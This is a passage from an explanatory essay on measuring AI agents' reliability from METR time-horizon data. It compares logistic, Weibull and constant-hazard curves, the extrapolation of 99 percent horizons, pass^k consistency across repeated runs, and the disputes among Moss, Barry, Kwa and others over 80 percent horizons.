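*t* = *h*(1/*p* − 1)^(1/β).

An 80 percent success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so the formula divides the 50 percent horizon by 4^(1/β). At 95 percent the odds are 19 to 1 and the divisor is 19^(1/β). At 99 percent the divisor is 99^(1/β). An agent with a slope β of 1 and a 50 percent horizon of 99 minutes would have a 99 percent horizon of one minute, and a flatter slope would make it shorter.

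The curve has only two parameters, *h* and β, so an agent's 50 and 80 percent horizons determine all its others. The 50 percent horizon is *h*, and dividing it by the 80 percent horizon gives 4^(1/β), which can be solved for β.

### Two agents that change places

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, make a good example because their 80 percent horizons are almost the same and their 50 percent horizons are not. As noted earlier, METR gives GPT-5 horizons of 137 and 25 minutes. For Opus 4.5, METR estimated 4 hours 49 minutes, or 289 minutes, at 50 percent. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports the model's 80 percent horizon as 27 minutes. The gap ratios are 5.5 and 10.7, so the slopes are about 0.81 for GPT-5 and 0.58 for Opus 4.5. (The slopes in the earlier comparison with human reliability are per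 doubling of human time. Multiplying by 0.69 converts these to that scale and gives about 0.4 for Opus 4.5, in agreement with the figure there.)

| Success rate | Divisor | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1 | 137 minutes | 289 minutes |
| 80 percent | 4^(1/β) | 25 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 95 percent | 19^(1/β) | 3.7 minutes | 1.9 minutes |
| 99 percent | 99^(1/β) | 30 seconds | 7 seconds |

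Opus 4.5's horizon is twice GPT-5's at 50 percent but less than a quarter of it at 99 percent. The two curves cross at a success rate of about 82 percent, just above the highest level METR reports. Someone who took the 99 percent horizon as a measure of trustworthiness would conclude that Opus 4.5 was much less fit than GPT-5 to work unattended, although nobody measured either agent at 99 percent.

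The published horizons are too uncertain to support that conclusion. METR's 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.5 at 50 percent runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In METR's note on limitations, the writer says he has no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. For GPT-5, a reply in tdko's thread gives intervals of 1 to 4.5 hours at 50 percent and 8 to 65 minutes at 80 percent.

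Extrapolation makes these errors larger. In METR's formula, the 99 percent horizon equals the 50 percent horizon divided by the gap ratio to the power of 3.3, so if the gap ratio is wrong by a factor of two, the 99 percent horizon is wrong by a factor of ten. GPT-5's 80 percent horizon is estimated at 25 minutes, but 12.5 minutes is also inside its interval, and 50 minutes is well inside it. With the 50 percent horizon unchanged, an 80 percent horizon of 50 minutes would give a 99 percent horizon of about five minutes, and an 80 percent horizon of 12.5 minutes would give one of three seconds.

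Both extrapolated 99 percent horizons also fall where the smooth curve fits badly. METR's tasks of 30 seconds or less are single steps, and the longer ones are small software jobs. Kwa and colleagues found a jump in success rates between the two groups. They concluded that their data were too limited to measure even a 95 percent horizon with confidence.

Opus 4.5 may have the shorter 99 percent horizon because it is better at long tasks. The Decoder concludes from the two published horizons that Opus 4.5 mainly does better on longer tasks. Its extra successes on those tasks raise the right-hand end of its curve and flatten the whole curve. METR's statistical model has only two adjustable numbers, so it cannot fit the top and bottom of the curve separately. For this reason, METR warns in its note that progress on hard tasks can lower an agent's 80 percent horizon. This effect is much stronger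 at 99 percent. An agent could improve on eight-hour tasks, perform exactly as before on one-minute tasks, and end up with a shorter 99 percent horizon.

All four inputs come from the older suite, TH1.0, and predate a correction that METR made on 3 March 2026. The earlier method made every curve slightly too flat, so the correction would probably lengthen both agents' 95 and 99 percent horizons.

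### Why failures on easy tasks matter so much

Alexander Barry explains the correction in METR's note on modelling assumptions. METR fits *h* and β by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make an agent's observed results most probable. Before the correction, its program also subtracted a penalty that grew with the square of β. Such penalties, called regularization, are commonly used to keep fitted values from becoming extreme, but this one pushed every slope towards zero.

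The error made the 50 percent horizons of strong agents too long and those of weak agents too short. Most tasks in the suite are shorter than a strong agent's horizon, so the position of its curve depends mainly on short tasks, and when the penalty flattens the curve, it reaches 50 percent at a longer task length. A weak agent's curve depends more on tasks longer than its horizon, so flattening it moves the 50 percent point to a shorter length. The penalty generally lowered 80 percent horizons for all agents. METR's program still contains the penalty, but METR made it too small relative to the rest of the calculation to have any practical effect.

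Failures on very easy tasks can flatten a curve in the same way, and removing the penalty does not prevent this. The logistic curve rises quickly towards 100 percent as tasks get shorter, so it predicts almost certain success on the shortest ones. Maximum likelihood heavily penalizes confident but wrong predictions. Suppose an agent fails 10 of 100 runs on tasks where the curve predicts 99.9 percent success. Lowering the prediction to 90 percent would raise the log-likelihood, which METR maximizes, by about 37 points. On 100 runs where the agent succeeds half the time, predicting 60 percent success instead of 50 lowers the log-likelihood by only about 2 points. The best-fitting curve therefore follows the easy failures closely, even if it fits the middle of the range less well. Because the curve has only two adjustable numbers, it can do this only by becoming flatter everywhere.

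To test how much this matters, Barry took the results of Claude Opus 4.6, then the agent with the longest 50 percent horizon, and changed every run on a task under 15 minutes to a success. The altered results are strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80 percent horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. This happened because removing the failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper. Extending both curves to 99 percent gives a horizon of about 19 seconds for the real results and about four minutes for the altered ones.

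The same change did not substantially reduce the 50 percent horizon for the other agents. Opus 4.6 is more sensitive because its horizon is near the long end of the suite, which has no tasks over 30 hours. Few results on longer tasks constrain the curve there, so failures on easy tasks have more influence on where it crosses 50 percent.

Failures on easy tasks should stay in the data when the aim is to measure reliability. An agent that sometimes fails at a one-minute job is less reliable than one that never does, and a 99 percent horizon is supposed to capture that difference. A logistic curve captures it badly because these failures change the curve's estimate of how quickly success declines with task length, when the agent might fail at a small, steady rate however short the task is.

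### Other curves through the same results

Drew Nguyen and William Fithian define the horizon at success rate *q* as the human time at which an agent's average success rate, over all tasks of that length, equals *q*. Any curve that falls steadily as tasks get longer, logistic or not, can provide an estimate.

Barry tried about ten alternatives to the logistic curve. Some have thicker tails, meaning they approach 100 percent more slowly on short tasks. One comes from survival analysis. Others minimize the squared difference between predicted and observed success rates, so a few confident mistakes affect the fit less. Barry also tried methods that assume no particular formula, such as a rolling average over tasks of similar length.

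For Opus 4.6, the reasonable methods give horizons that differ by a factor of about 1.5 at 50 percent and 2 at 80 percent. They usually give a shorter 50 percent horizon than METR's curve and a longer 80 percent one. Most other agents' horizons change less.

At 50 percent, this spread is small compared with the uncertainty about the tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours, a thirteenfold range. When Barry left out the public tasks, about 15 percent of the total, the model's 50 percent horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because this removed a few RE-Bench tasks on which it had done very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Barry suspects that the drop shows how much a few tasks can matter. He thinks the choice of tasks adds more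 uncertainty than the method of analysis.

The shape of the curve matters much more at 99 percent. One of Barry's thick-tailed alternatives is the Cauchy curve. When drawn through GPT-5's published 50 and 80 percent horizons, it matches METR's curve at both points, but it gives a 95 percent horizon of about three seconds instead of 3.7 minutes, and a 99 percent horizon of less than a trillionth of a second. The 99 percent figure is absurd, and Barry does not list the Cauchy curve among those that best predicted new results, but the 50 and 80 percent horizons alone cannot rule it out.

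Statisticians disagree even about the 80 percent horizon. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) refits METR's results with a model in which tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. The model gives two 80 percent horizons, one for a task of typical difficulty and one for a task picked at random. They differ because, when success rates are high, hard tasks lower the average more than easy tasks raise it. For example, an agent might succeed 90 percent of the time on a typical one-hour task, 99 percent on an easy one and 45 percent on a hard one that is equally far from typical. If half the one-hour tasks were easy and half were hard, the agent would average 72 percent.

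Moss estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet has an 80 percent horizon of 21 minutes on typical tasks and 0.8 minutes on random ones. METR's figure is about 15 minutes. Moss concluded that METR's 80 percent horizons are roughly ten times too long for practical purposes.

METR's researchers replied that their curve already includes the hard tasks because they fit it to every run at each length. Moss withdrew his claim that METR's figures describe typical tasks, but he still doubts that they match the horizon for random tasks. Barry agreed with Moss that the random-task horizon is the right one to report, but his own similar model had given 80 percent horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent agents. The two refits therefore differ by a factor of roughly 20. Barry suspects that much of the difference comes from tasks whose human times are only estimates, because Moss's model treats errors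 in those times as real differences in difficulty. Moss thinks that current estimates of 80 percent horizons depend mostly on analysts' assumptions.

### A ceiling on reliability

One of Barry's alternatives allows directly for failures on trivial tasks. It multiplies the logistic curve's success rate by 0.995, so an agent fails at least one run in 200 however short the task is. The horizon formula becomes

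*t* = *h*(0.995/*p* − 1)^(1/β).

The ceiling has little effect at 80 percent. The term in brackets falls from 0.25 to 0.244, which shortens an agent's horizon by a few percent if *h* and β stay the same. At 99 percent, the term falls by half, from 1/99 to 1/198. An agent fails one time in 100 at its 99 percent horizon, and with the ceiling, half of those failures have nothing to do with task length. GPT-5's 99 percent horizon would fall from 30 seconds to 12, and that of Opus 4.5 from 7 seconds to 2. At 99.5 percent the term reaches zero, and above that level the agent has no horizon because no task is short enough.

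These examples keep *h* and β fixed. A proper refit would change both, because the ceiling accounts for some of the failures on easy tasks and the rest of the curve can be steeper. Barry's results imply that refitting with the ceiling raises Opus 4.6's 80 percent horizon from about 70 minutes to 77, but lowers its extrapolated 99 percent horizon from about 19 seconds to 11.

Barry based the ceiling on research suggesting that people fail at trivial tasks 0.5 to 1 percent of the time, and he notes that he did not consider the exact value carefully. If he had used 1 percent, the ceiling would have been 99 percent, and no agent would have had a 99 percent horizon longer than zero. Anyone reporting a 99 percent horizon therefore has to measure the failure rate on trivial tasks first. For unattended work, that rate may be more useful than the horizon, because it limits how reliable the agent can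 be on any task, and splitting the work into smaller pieces would not lower it.

### One slope for all agents

An evaluator can choose among these curves by testing how well each predicts results not used to fit it. METR's tasks fall into about 80 families of similar tasks. For each agent and each family, Barry fitted the curves without that agent's results on the family, then used the curves to predict those results. He left out whole families because tasks within a family can be so alike that results on one reveal the results on another.

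The best predictions came from the logistic curve with one slope shared by all agents and a separate 50 percent horizon for each. Barry arrived at this version through the regularization error. There was no good reason to push every slope towards zero, but pushing each one towards the average seemed sensible. The harder he pushed, the better the predictions became, until all the slopes were equal. He concluded that estimating a separate slope for each agent adds noise that outweighs the benefit.

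Nguyen and Fithian later confirmed the result with 26 AI systems. They divided the task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. They evaluated the predictions on 12 measures, combining four ways of scoring errors with three ways of weighting the tasks. The shared slope did better than separate slopes on 11 of the 12. The exception was one of the three measures that assess the 50 percent horizon directly.

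With a shared slope, the gap ratio is the same for every agent and the growth trend is the same at every threshold. The agent with the longest 50 percent horizon also has the longest 99 percent horizon, so GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 could not change places. Their reversal depends entirely on the difference between their estimated slopes. A ranking at 99 percent relies on differences in slope more than any other result does, and the better predictions suggest that METR has too little data to estimate those differences well, though they do not prove that all agents have the same slope.

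The absolute figures also change, as the table shows by comparing three versions of the logistic curve for Claude Opus 4.6. The 50 and 80 percent horizons follow from Barry's results, and the last column extends each curve to 99 percent.

| Curve | 50 percent | 80 percent | 99 percent (extrapolated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate slope | 12 hours | 70 minutes | 19 seconds |
| Separate slope with a 99.5 percent ceiling | 11 hours | 77 minutes | 11 seconds |
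| Shared slope | 8.4 hours | 96 minutes | 2 minutes |

The longest and shortest estimates differ by a factor of about 1.4 at both 50 and 80 percent, and about 11 at 99 percent. Barry found that the shared slope predicted best and that most of the other logistic curves did about equally well, so his test gives only a modest reason to prefer the 99 percent estimate of two minutes over the one of 11 seconds.

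A more flexible curve might help. METR's note on limitations recommends a spline, a smooth curve made of several joined pieces, to anyone who wants to measure higher success rates and has enough tasks. Barry's splines did not beat the simpler curves. Nguyen and Fithian suspect this is because he fitted a separate spline to each agent. Their own models, which use one spline for all agents, did better than the shared-slope logistic curve on all 12 measures. The clearest gains were for agents with 50 percent horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, where the splines can follow the stretch in which longer tasks are hardly any harder. For the strongest agents, the splines and the logistic curve nearly coincide. None of the 12 measures specifically tests a 95 or 99 percent horizon, so a curve could score well on all of them and still be badly wrong at those levels.

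## Separating tasks an agent never solves from runs that fail by chance

An agent with an 80 percent success rate might complete every task in four runs out of five, or it might complete four-fifths of the tasks every time and the rest never. METR's curve does not distinguish between these two cases, because it predicts only the average success rate over all tasks of a given length.

Real agents fall in between. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third, failed every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

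METR now runs an agent six times per task, which is too few to show that the agent always or never solves it. An agent with a 90 percent chance of success on a task will pass all six runs 53 percent of the time. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that a task with no successes may still have a success rate above zero. With more runs, GPT-5 would probably show mixed results on some of the tasks it seemed always or never to solve.

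### What each kind of failure means for delegated work

Suppose a company gives an agent the same 100 jobs every month, and the agent completes 80 percent of them on average. If the same 20 jobs always fail, the company can identify them in the first month, give them to its staff, and leave the other 80 to the agent. If every job has a one-in-five chance of failing, about 20 still fail each month, but last month's results do not help predict which ones. The company then has to check all 100 or accept the failures.

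Retrying a task helps only if the agent failed by chance. If each attempt has an independent 80 percent chance of success, a second attempt raises the overall success rate to 96 percent and a third raises it to 99.2 percent, provided someone notices each failure. If the agent never completes the task, further attempts only add to the cost.

A retry does not undo a violation. If an agent deletes someone's files in one run and behaves well in the next, the files are still gone. A violation that always occurs on one particular job is easier to deal with than one that occurs by chance, because the company can stop giving the agent that job. It is also easier to find, because an evaluator who runs that job once will see it, whereas six runs of a job have only a 6 percent chance of revealing a violation that occurs in 1 percent of runs.

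Past results on a task help predict the next run to the extent that tasks differ in how often the agent solves them. In a simplified version of the GPT-5 example, the agent always solves a third of the tasks, never solves another third, and solves each of the rest in half of its runs. Before the first run of a task, the chance of success is 50 percent. It rises to 83 percent after one success and 94 percent after three, because the task is more likely to be one the agent always solves. After one failure, it falls to 17 percent. These figures apply only when the agent gets the same task again under the same conditions.

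### Requiring several successes in a row

The usual measure of consistency is pass^k, the probability that *k* separate runs of the same task all succeed. It comes from τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark in which agents handle simulated customer-service requests. If an agent succeeds in *c* of its *n* runs on a task, the estimate is

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. The formula gives the share of all possible groups of *k* runs in which every run succeeded. With five successes in six runs, there are 15 possible groups of four runs, and five of them leave out the failure, so the estimate of pass^4 is 33 percent. An evaluator then averages the estimates over all tasks.

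Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power would give 48 percent for the same six runs, but this method gives estimates that are too high on average, because a lucky set of runs raises the fourth power by more than an equally unlucky set lowers it. The formula is unbiased if the runs are independent and have the same chance of success. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that earlier attempts must therefore leave nothing behind that could affect later ones. For example, a half-finished program left on the server by the first run could change the second run's chance of success.

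The table compares two invented agents that both have an average success rate of 80 percent. One has an 80 percent chance of solving each task, and the other always solves four tasks in five and never solves the fifth.

| Measure | 80 percent on every task | Four tasks in five, every time |
|---|---|---|
| One run succeeds | 80 percent | 80 percent |
| Two runs both succeed | 64 percent | 80 percent |
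| Four runs all succeed (pass^4) | 41 percent | 80 percent |
| Ten runs all succeed | 11 percent | 80 percent |
| At least one of four runs succeeds | 99.8 percent | 80 percent |

The last row shows the measure pass@k for *k* = 4. The gap between pass@4 and pass^4 is 59 percentage points for the first agent and zero for the second.

Whenever success rates differ between tasks, pass^k is higher than the average success rate raised to the power *k*. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, Tran-Truong and Le (2026) suggest using the size of this excess to detect hidden differences between tasks. On τ-bench's retail tasks, OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o succeeded in 61 percent of single runs and had a pass^8 of about 25 percent. If it had had a 61 percent chance on every task, its pass^8 would have been 2 percent, so it must have been much more consistent on some tasks than on others. Many people nonetheless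 read the 25 percent figure as a sign of poor consistency.

Newer models also have failures that recur. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) reports results from three attempts at each of its analytical tasks, which require the agent to decide whether to go ahead, divert or stop. On the "stop" tasks, GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 equalled its pass@3, so it got each task right either every time or never. On the "divert" tasks, 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero, and the best reached 11 percent. *DMAIC-Bench* concludes that failures on these tasks persist across attempts, but a pass^3 of zero doesn't establish this, since an agent that got every task right in exactly two of its three attempts would also score zero.

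### How often repeated runs agree

In METR's data, an agent's runs on the same task agree far more often than they would by chance. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that all of an agent's runs on a task would have the same result about 60 percent of the time if the runs were independent and the fitted curve gave the right success rate for each task. The observed figure was 83 percent.

The overall figures understate the difference on tasks near an agent's horizon because the suite has many very easy and very hard tasks, which produce unanimous results under any model. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR's formula gives GPT-5 a success rate of 45 to 58 percent. At those rates, fewer than 5 percent of sets of six independent runs would be unanimous, but about two-thirds of GPT-5's were.

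Runs might also agree because of shared faults. If a server problem affects all the runs METR starts on the same afternoon, they could all fail on a task the agent can usually solve. Zhao (2026) tested this in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* by comparing runs that started close together with runs that started at different times. In both TH1.0 and TH1.1, runs from the same batch agreed no more often than the others, to within the margin of error. But the test is weak, detecting a modest extra correlation of 0.1 in at most 13 percent of simulations. Differences between tasks are the more likely explanation for most of the agreement, but shared faults could account for some of it.

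Chance failures still matter. In tests described in AI as Normal Technology's *Towards a science of AI agent reliability*, researchers ran each task five times with reworded instructions. Agents often failed when repeating tasks they could solve. Over 18 months, reliability had improved only modestly while accuracy improved substantially. For every model it covers, a Princeton tracker of agent reliability shows a substantial gap between pass@k (at least one of k runs succeeds) and pass^k (all k runs succeed).

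### A model that allows for both kinds of failure

METR's standard fit treats all runs as independent, given the task's human time. Nguyen and Fithian's second model drops this assumption. It gives each task a difficulty, which it estimates from the results of all 26 AI systems in the data. The task's human time sets the expected difficulty. One random term then allows a whole family of related tasks to be harder or easier than expected, and another does the same for each task within the family. For an agent of ability α and a task of difficulty θ, the expected success rate *p* follows from

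log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = α − βθ,

with the same slope β for every agent.

An agent may be unusually good or bad at a particular task, so difficulty cannot explain all the agreement between runs. The model draws the agent's actual success rate on each task from a beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between 0 and 1, with average *p*, and uses that rate for all of the agent's runs on the task. A single number ρ, the correlation between runs, determines how far the rates spread around *p*. If ρ is 0, every rate equals *p*, and as ρ approaches 1, the rates move towards either 0 or 1.

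For tasks with an expected success rate of 80 percent, pass^4 is 41 percent when ρ is 0, 47 percent when it is 0.1 and 64 percent when it is 0.5. It approaches 80 percent as ρ approaches 1, so the two invented agents are at opposite ends of this scale. Barry earlier tried a similar model for METR with the correlation fixed at 0.1, whereas Nguyen and Fithian estimate it from the data. Their model also gives less weight to repeated runs on one task, since they partly provide the same information.

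The model calculates a horizon by averaging the success rate over all the difficulties that tasks of a given length might have. The resulting curves did better than the shared-slope logistic curve on all 12 of Nguyen and Fithian's measures. Those measures cover only the average success rate at each length, so they do not test whether the model predicts pass^k correctly. The model also assumes that ρ is the same for every agent, so it is poorly suited to showing whether newer agents are more consistent than older ones.

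### A horizon for four successes

Another approach is to fit the curve to pass^4 directly, as Alfredo Merlet Echavarría did with METR's data in an October 2026 preprint, *The reliability gap*. According to Zhao, requiring four successes instead of one shortened the 50 percent horizon by an average factor of 2.33 on TH1.0 and 2.39 on TH1.1 across models.

This drop is much smaller than independent failures would cause. If all tasks of the same length had the same success rate, an agent would need a rate of 84 percent to have an even chance of four successes in a row. By METR's formula, GPT-5's 50 percent horizon is nearly eight times its 84 percent horizon of about 18 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5's is about 17 times its 84 percent horizon. If agents instead solved each task either every time or never, requiring four successes would not shorten the horizon at all. Merlet Echavarría's averages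 therefore suggest that differences between tasks explain much of the failure rate, although the averages cover a different mix of models from these two examples.

If the average ratio applied to GPT-5, its 50 percent horizon for four successes would be a little under an hour, more than twice its ordinary 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes. Requiring four successes can therefore be less strict than using the ordinary 80 percent horizon, because the agent may still fail at least once on half the tasks at that length.

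Merlet Echavarría interprets the ratio as a gap in reliability. Zhao uses the agreement between repeated runs to study whether the risk of failure rises or falls as a task goes on.

### Moss's case for much shorter 80 percent horizons

Jonas Moss's claim that METR's 80 percent horizons are about ten times too long also rests on differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length. Moss's *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (February 2026) models a task's difficulty as depending on its human time plus a random amount. Moss found that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as an average task 4.7 times longer, so a one-hour task could easily be as hard for an agent as an average task of almost five hours, or as easy as one of 13 minutes. At two standard deviations, the factor is about 23.

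Moss's two 80 percent horizons differ because of this variation. The "typical" horizon is for a task of average difficulty for its length, and the "marginal" horizon is for a task picked at random. The two are equal at 50 percent, where hard tasks lower the average success rate as much as easy ones raise it.

Moss argues that the marginal horizon is the one that matters in practice. This is true for someone who gives an agent an unfamiliar job and cannot tell whether it is hard for its length. If the agent has already attempted the job many times, its record on that job is a better guide.

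The best agents in Moss's data had a marginal 80 percent horizon of roughly six minutes. He thought this sounded short, given his own experience, but was willing to believe it because models often need several tries to get the details right. The choice of definition affects the horizon's level more than its growth. If ability keeps growing steadily, Moss's model predicts that agents will reach an 80 percent horizon of one month in February 2029 by the typical definition and in October 2030 by the marginal one.

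### The replies from METR

Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's founding study, raised the objection that METR's curve already includes the hard tasks. He added that METR could not have calculated a typical horizon, because its method never estimates the average difficulty of tasks at each length. Barry agreed that differences in difficulty affect the curve's shape even though the model does not explicitly include them. Even if an agent's success rate falls steeply with difficulty, its average success rate falls only gradually with task length when tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty.

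Moss conceded that METR's figures were not typical horizons, but he doubted that they were marginal horizons, because he thought calculating marginal horizons required averaging explicitly over the random differences between tasks.

Kwa also expected a better model to give longer 80 percent horizons than METR's, which is the opposite of what Moss found. Real differences in difficulty and errors in the human times both flatten METR's curve and shorten its 80 percent horizons. A marginal horizon should reflect the differences in difficulty but not the errors, so it should be longer than METR's figure. For the last agent in Moss's chart, which Kwa took to be Claude Opus 4.5, Moss had a typical horizon of about 110 minutes and a marginal one of 5. Kwa gave METR's figure as 42 minutes, up from the 27 minutes METR first reported on TH1.0.

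Barry's model fits Kwa's expectation, since its marginal 80 percent horizons for recent agents were about twice as long as METR's. He cautioned that his 50 percent horizons were often longer too, partly because of how he selected the data, and that most of the differences were within the margin of error. He attributed his disagreement with Moss mainly to errors in the estimated human times. He had heard that, for some tasks that had both times, only 60 percent of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time. Barry used only tasks that people had completed to calculate his horizons, and Moss agreed that this could explain why his own marginal horizons were shorter.

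Barry later estimated, in METR's note on modelling assumptions, that 80 percent of single human attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80 percent of expert estimates are within a factor of four. Correcting for these errors might lengthen METR's 80 percent horizons by about 20 percent, though he thought any increase from zero to 50 percent was possible.

The strongest evidence against a tenfold error comes from Barry's local regression, which assumes no particular curve. It estimates the success rate at each length mainly from tasks of similar length, whether easy or hard. His results imply an 80 percent horizon of about 67 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, against 70 minutes from METR's curve. If the true figure were near seven minutes, the agent's success rate on tasks of 10 to 60 minutes would be below 80 percent, and the local regression should have detected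 this. Opus 4.6 was not in Moss's data, so the comparison is indirect. Moss's result may partly reflect his use of the same spread in difficulty for tasks of every length, whereas Nguyen and Fithian let the spread vary with length.

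## Choosing a model of how failure risk grows with task length

Estimating a 99 percent horizon means extending a curve from longer tasks to shorter ones, and one way to choose that curve is to assume how the hazard changes during a task. The hazard is the risk of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far. The same 50 percent horizon can go with very different 99 percent horizons, depending on whether the hazard stays constant, falls or rises as the task goes on.

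### A constant hazard

The simplest assumption is that the hazard never changes. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, judged that this fits METR's original data roughly as well as METR's logistic curve does, with one adjustable number instead of two. Each agent then has a half-life, like a radioactive substance, except that the unit is human time. If *h* is the agent's 50 percent horizon, its success rate on a task of length *t* is

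*p* = 2^(−*t*/*h*).

An agent with a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours succeeds at a quarter of 24-hour tasks and an eighth of 36-hour tasks. Its 80 percent horizon is about a third of its 50 percent horizon, its 90 percent horizon about a seventh and its 99 percent horizon about a seventieth. Each additional nine of reliability divides the horizon by about ten, so the 99.9 percent horizon is about one seven-hundredth of the 50 percent horizon.

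Ord's explanation is that a long task consists of many subtasks and the agent has to succeed at all of them. Their success rates multiply, as they do for separate jobs, so an agent that completes a day's work half the time completes two days' work only a quarter of the time. The predicted success rate is the same whether an hour's work is divided into six ten-minute pieces or sixty one-minute pieces.

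A constant hazard would also make every horizon grow at the same rate, because halving the hazard doubles all of them. With METR's original doubling time of seven months, the 99 percent horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50 percent horizon did. A shorter doubling time would reduce the delay in proportion.

Early evidence for a constant hazard was mixed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80 percent horizon was 15 minutes and its 50 percent horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. A constant hazard predicts about a third, but Ord considered the difference within the margin of error. The results for METR's human participants fit less well. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard predicts a success rate of about 6 percent at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20 percent of the time. Ord suggested that people may be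 better than agents at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the human curve may mix people of different ability.

### A falling hazard

By February 2026 Ord had changed his mind. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits the change to Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a more general curve to METR's data the month before. The Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things last, adds a shape *k* to the formula:

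*p* = 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*).

The hazard is constant if *k* is 1, falls as the task goes on if *k* is below 1, and rises if *k* is above 1. For example, an agent with a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours has a 5.6 percent risk of failing in each hour if *k* is 1. If *k* is 0.6, the risk is 14 percent in the first hour and 3.5 percent in the twelfth.

Hamilton's estimates of *k* were below 1 for every agent, which convinced Ord that hazards fall as a task goes on. Most estimates were around 0.6 and changed little over the years. Newer agents had lower hazards throughout a task, but their hazards fell in much the same way. For humans, *k* was about 0.37. A person with the same 50 percent horizon as an agent would therefore do better on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

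Ord expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a shape closer to the human one because its 50 percent horizon was long but its 80 percent horizon was ordinary. Instead, its estimated shape was similar to those of other agents. He suspected that there was too little data on any single model.

The table compares the curves for an agent with a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours. The last column uses METR's logistic curve with a slope of 0.6, close to Zhao's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6.

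| Success rate | Constant hazard | Weibull, shape 0.6 | Logistic, slope 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 12 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80 percent | 3 hours 52 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes | 1 hour 11 minutes |
| 95 percent | 53 minutes | 9 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 99 percent | 10 minutes | 37 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 99.9 percent | 1 minute | 0.8 seconds | 0.4 seconds |

The longest and shortest horizon estimates differ by a factor of about 3 at 80 percent reliability and about 30 at 99 percent. With a shape or slope of 0.6, each additional nine of reliability divides the horizon by nearly 50 instead of 10.

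The same parameter value has different effects in the Weibull and logistic formulas. Here the logistic curve gives the shorter 99 percent horizon, but Ord reports that when both curves are fitted to the same results, the Weibull horizon is only a twentieth of the logistic one. The order reverses because the logistic fit has a slope steeper than 0.6 when the Weibull fit has a shape of 0.6. The logistic curve fitted slightly better overall, but Ord slightly preferred the Weibull because he found it more plausible in advance. He concluded that 99 percent horizons are "deeply uncertain".

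### Why the curve cannot show whether the hazard falls

In a footnote to his first paper, Ord warned that if some tasks are harder than others of the same length, averaging over them can make a constant hazard look like a falling one. That warning applies to the conclusion he later drew.

Suppose an agent's hazard is constant on every task, with a half-life of one hour on hard tasks and ten hours on easy ones, and half the tasks of every length are hard. On one-hour tasks, the agent succeeds at 50 percent of the hard ones and 93 percent of the easy ones, so its average failure rate is 28 percent. On ten-hour tasks, it succeeds at almost none of the hard ones and half the easy ones, for an average success rate of 25.0 percent. On eleven-hour tasks the average is 23.4 percent, a relative drop of only 7 percent. Someone who treated the average curve as a single process would conclude that the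 hourly risk had fallen from 28 to 7 percent.

Zhao proved that this problem is general. A mixture of tasks with constant hazards, or of tasks with rising hazards, can produce any logistic curve with a slope of 1 or less, which means any logistic curve with a gap ratio of at least 4. Both kinds of mixture can also produce a Weibull curve with a shape below 1, so Hamilton's estimates do not show that the hazard falls on any individual task. In one of Zhao's simulations, the fitted Weibull shape was 0.53 even though every task had a constant hazard.

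More data of the same kind would not distinguish between the explanations, because they all predict exactly the same curve. But how the hazard changes within a task matters for supervising a job. If the hazard falls, most of the danger is at the start, and an agent that has worked well for several hours deserves more trust. If it rises, the later hours need closer checking, and dividing the job into shorter ones may help.

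### What repeated runs add

Repeated runs of the same task contain information that the average curve leaves out. If the hazard is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour version, because both require two hours without failure. This is true for easy and hard tasks alike, so it still holds when they are averaged together. If the hazard rises over the course of a task, two one-hour runs are more likely to both succeed than one two-hour run is, because neither reaches the more dangerous second hour, and if the hazard falls, they are less likely to.

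Zhao therefore plotted the probability of two successes (pass^2) against task length and compared this curve with the one for a single success. Under a constant hazard, two successes at any length should be as likely as one success at twice that length. If the factor between the two lengths is below two, it suggests a rising hazard, and if it is above two, it suggests a falling one. Using only pairs of runs that started in different batches, Zhao found a factor of about 1.23 for GPT-5 in TH1.0, with a 95 percent interval of 1.09 to 1.45.

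The next table shows how many frontier models had an interval entirely below two. Frontier models here are those with a 50 percent horizon of at least 100 minutes in Zhao's analysis.

| Data used | TH1.0 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks with estimated human times | No usable result | 0 of 6 |

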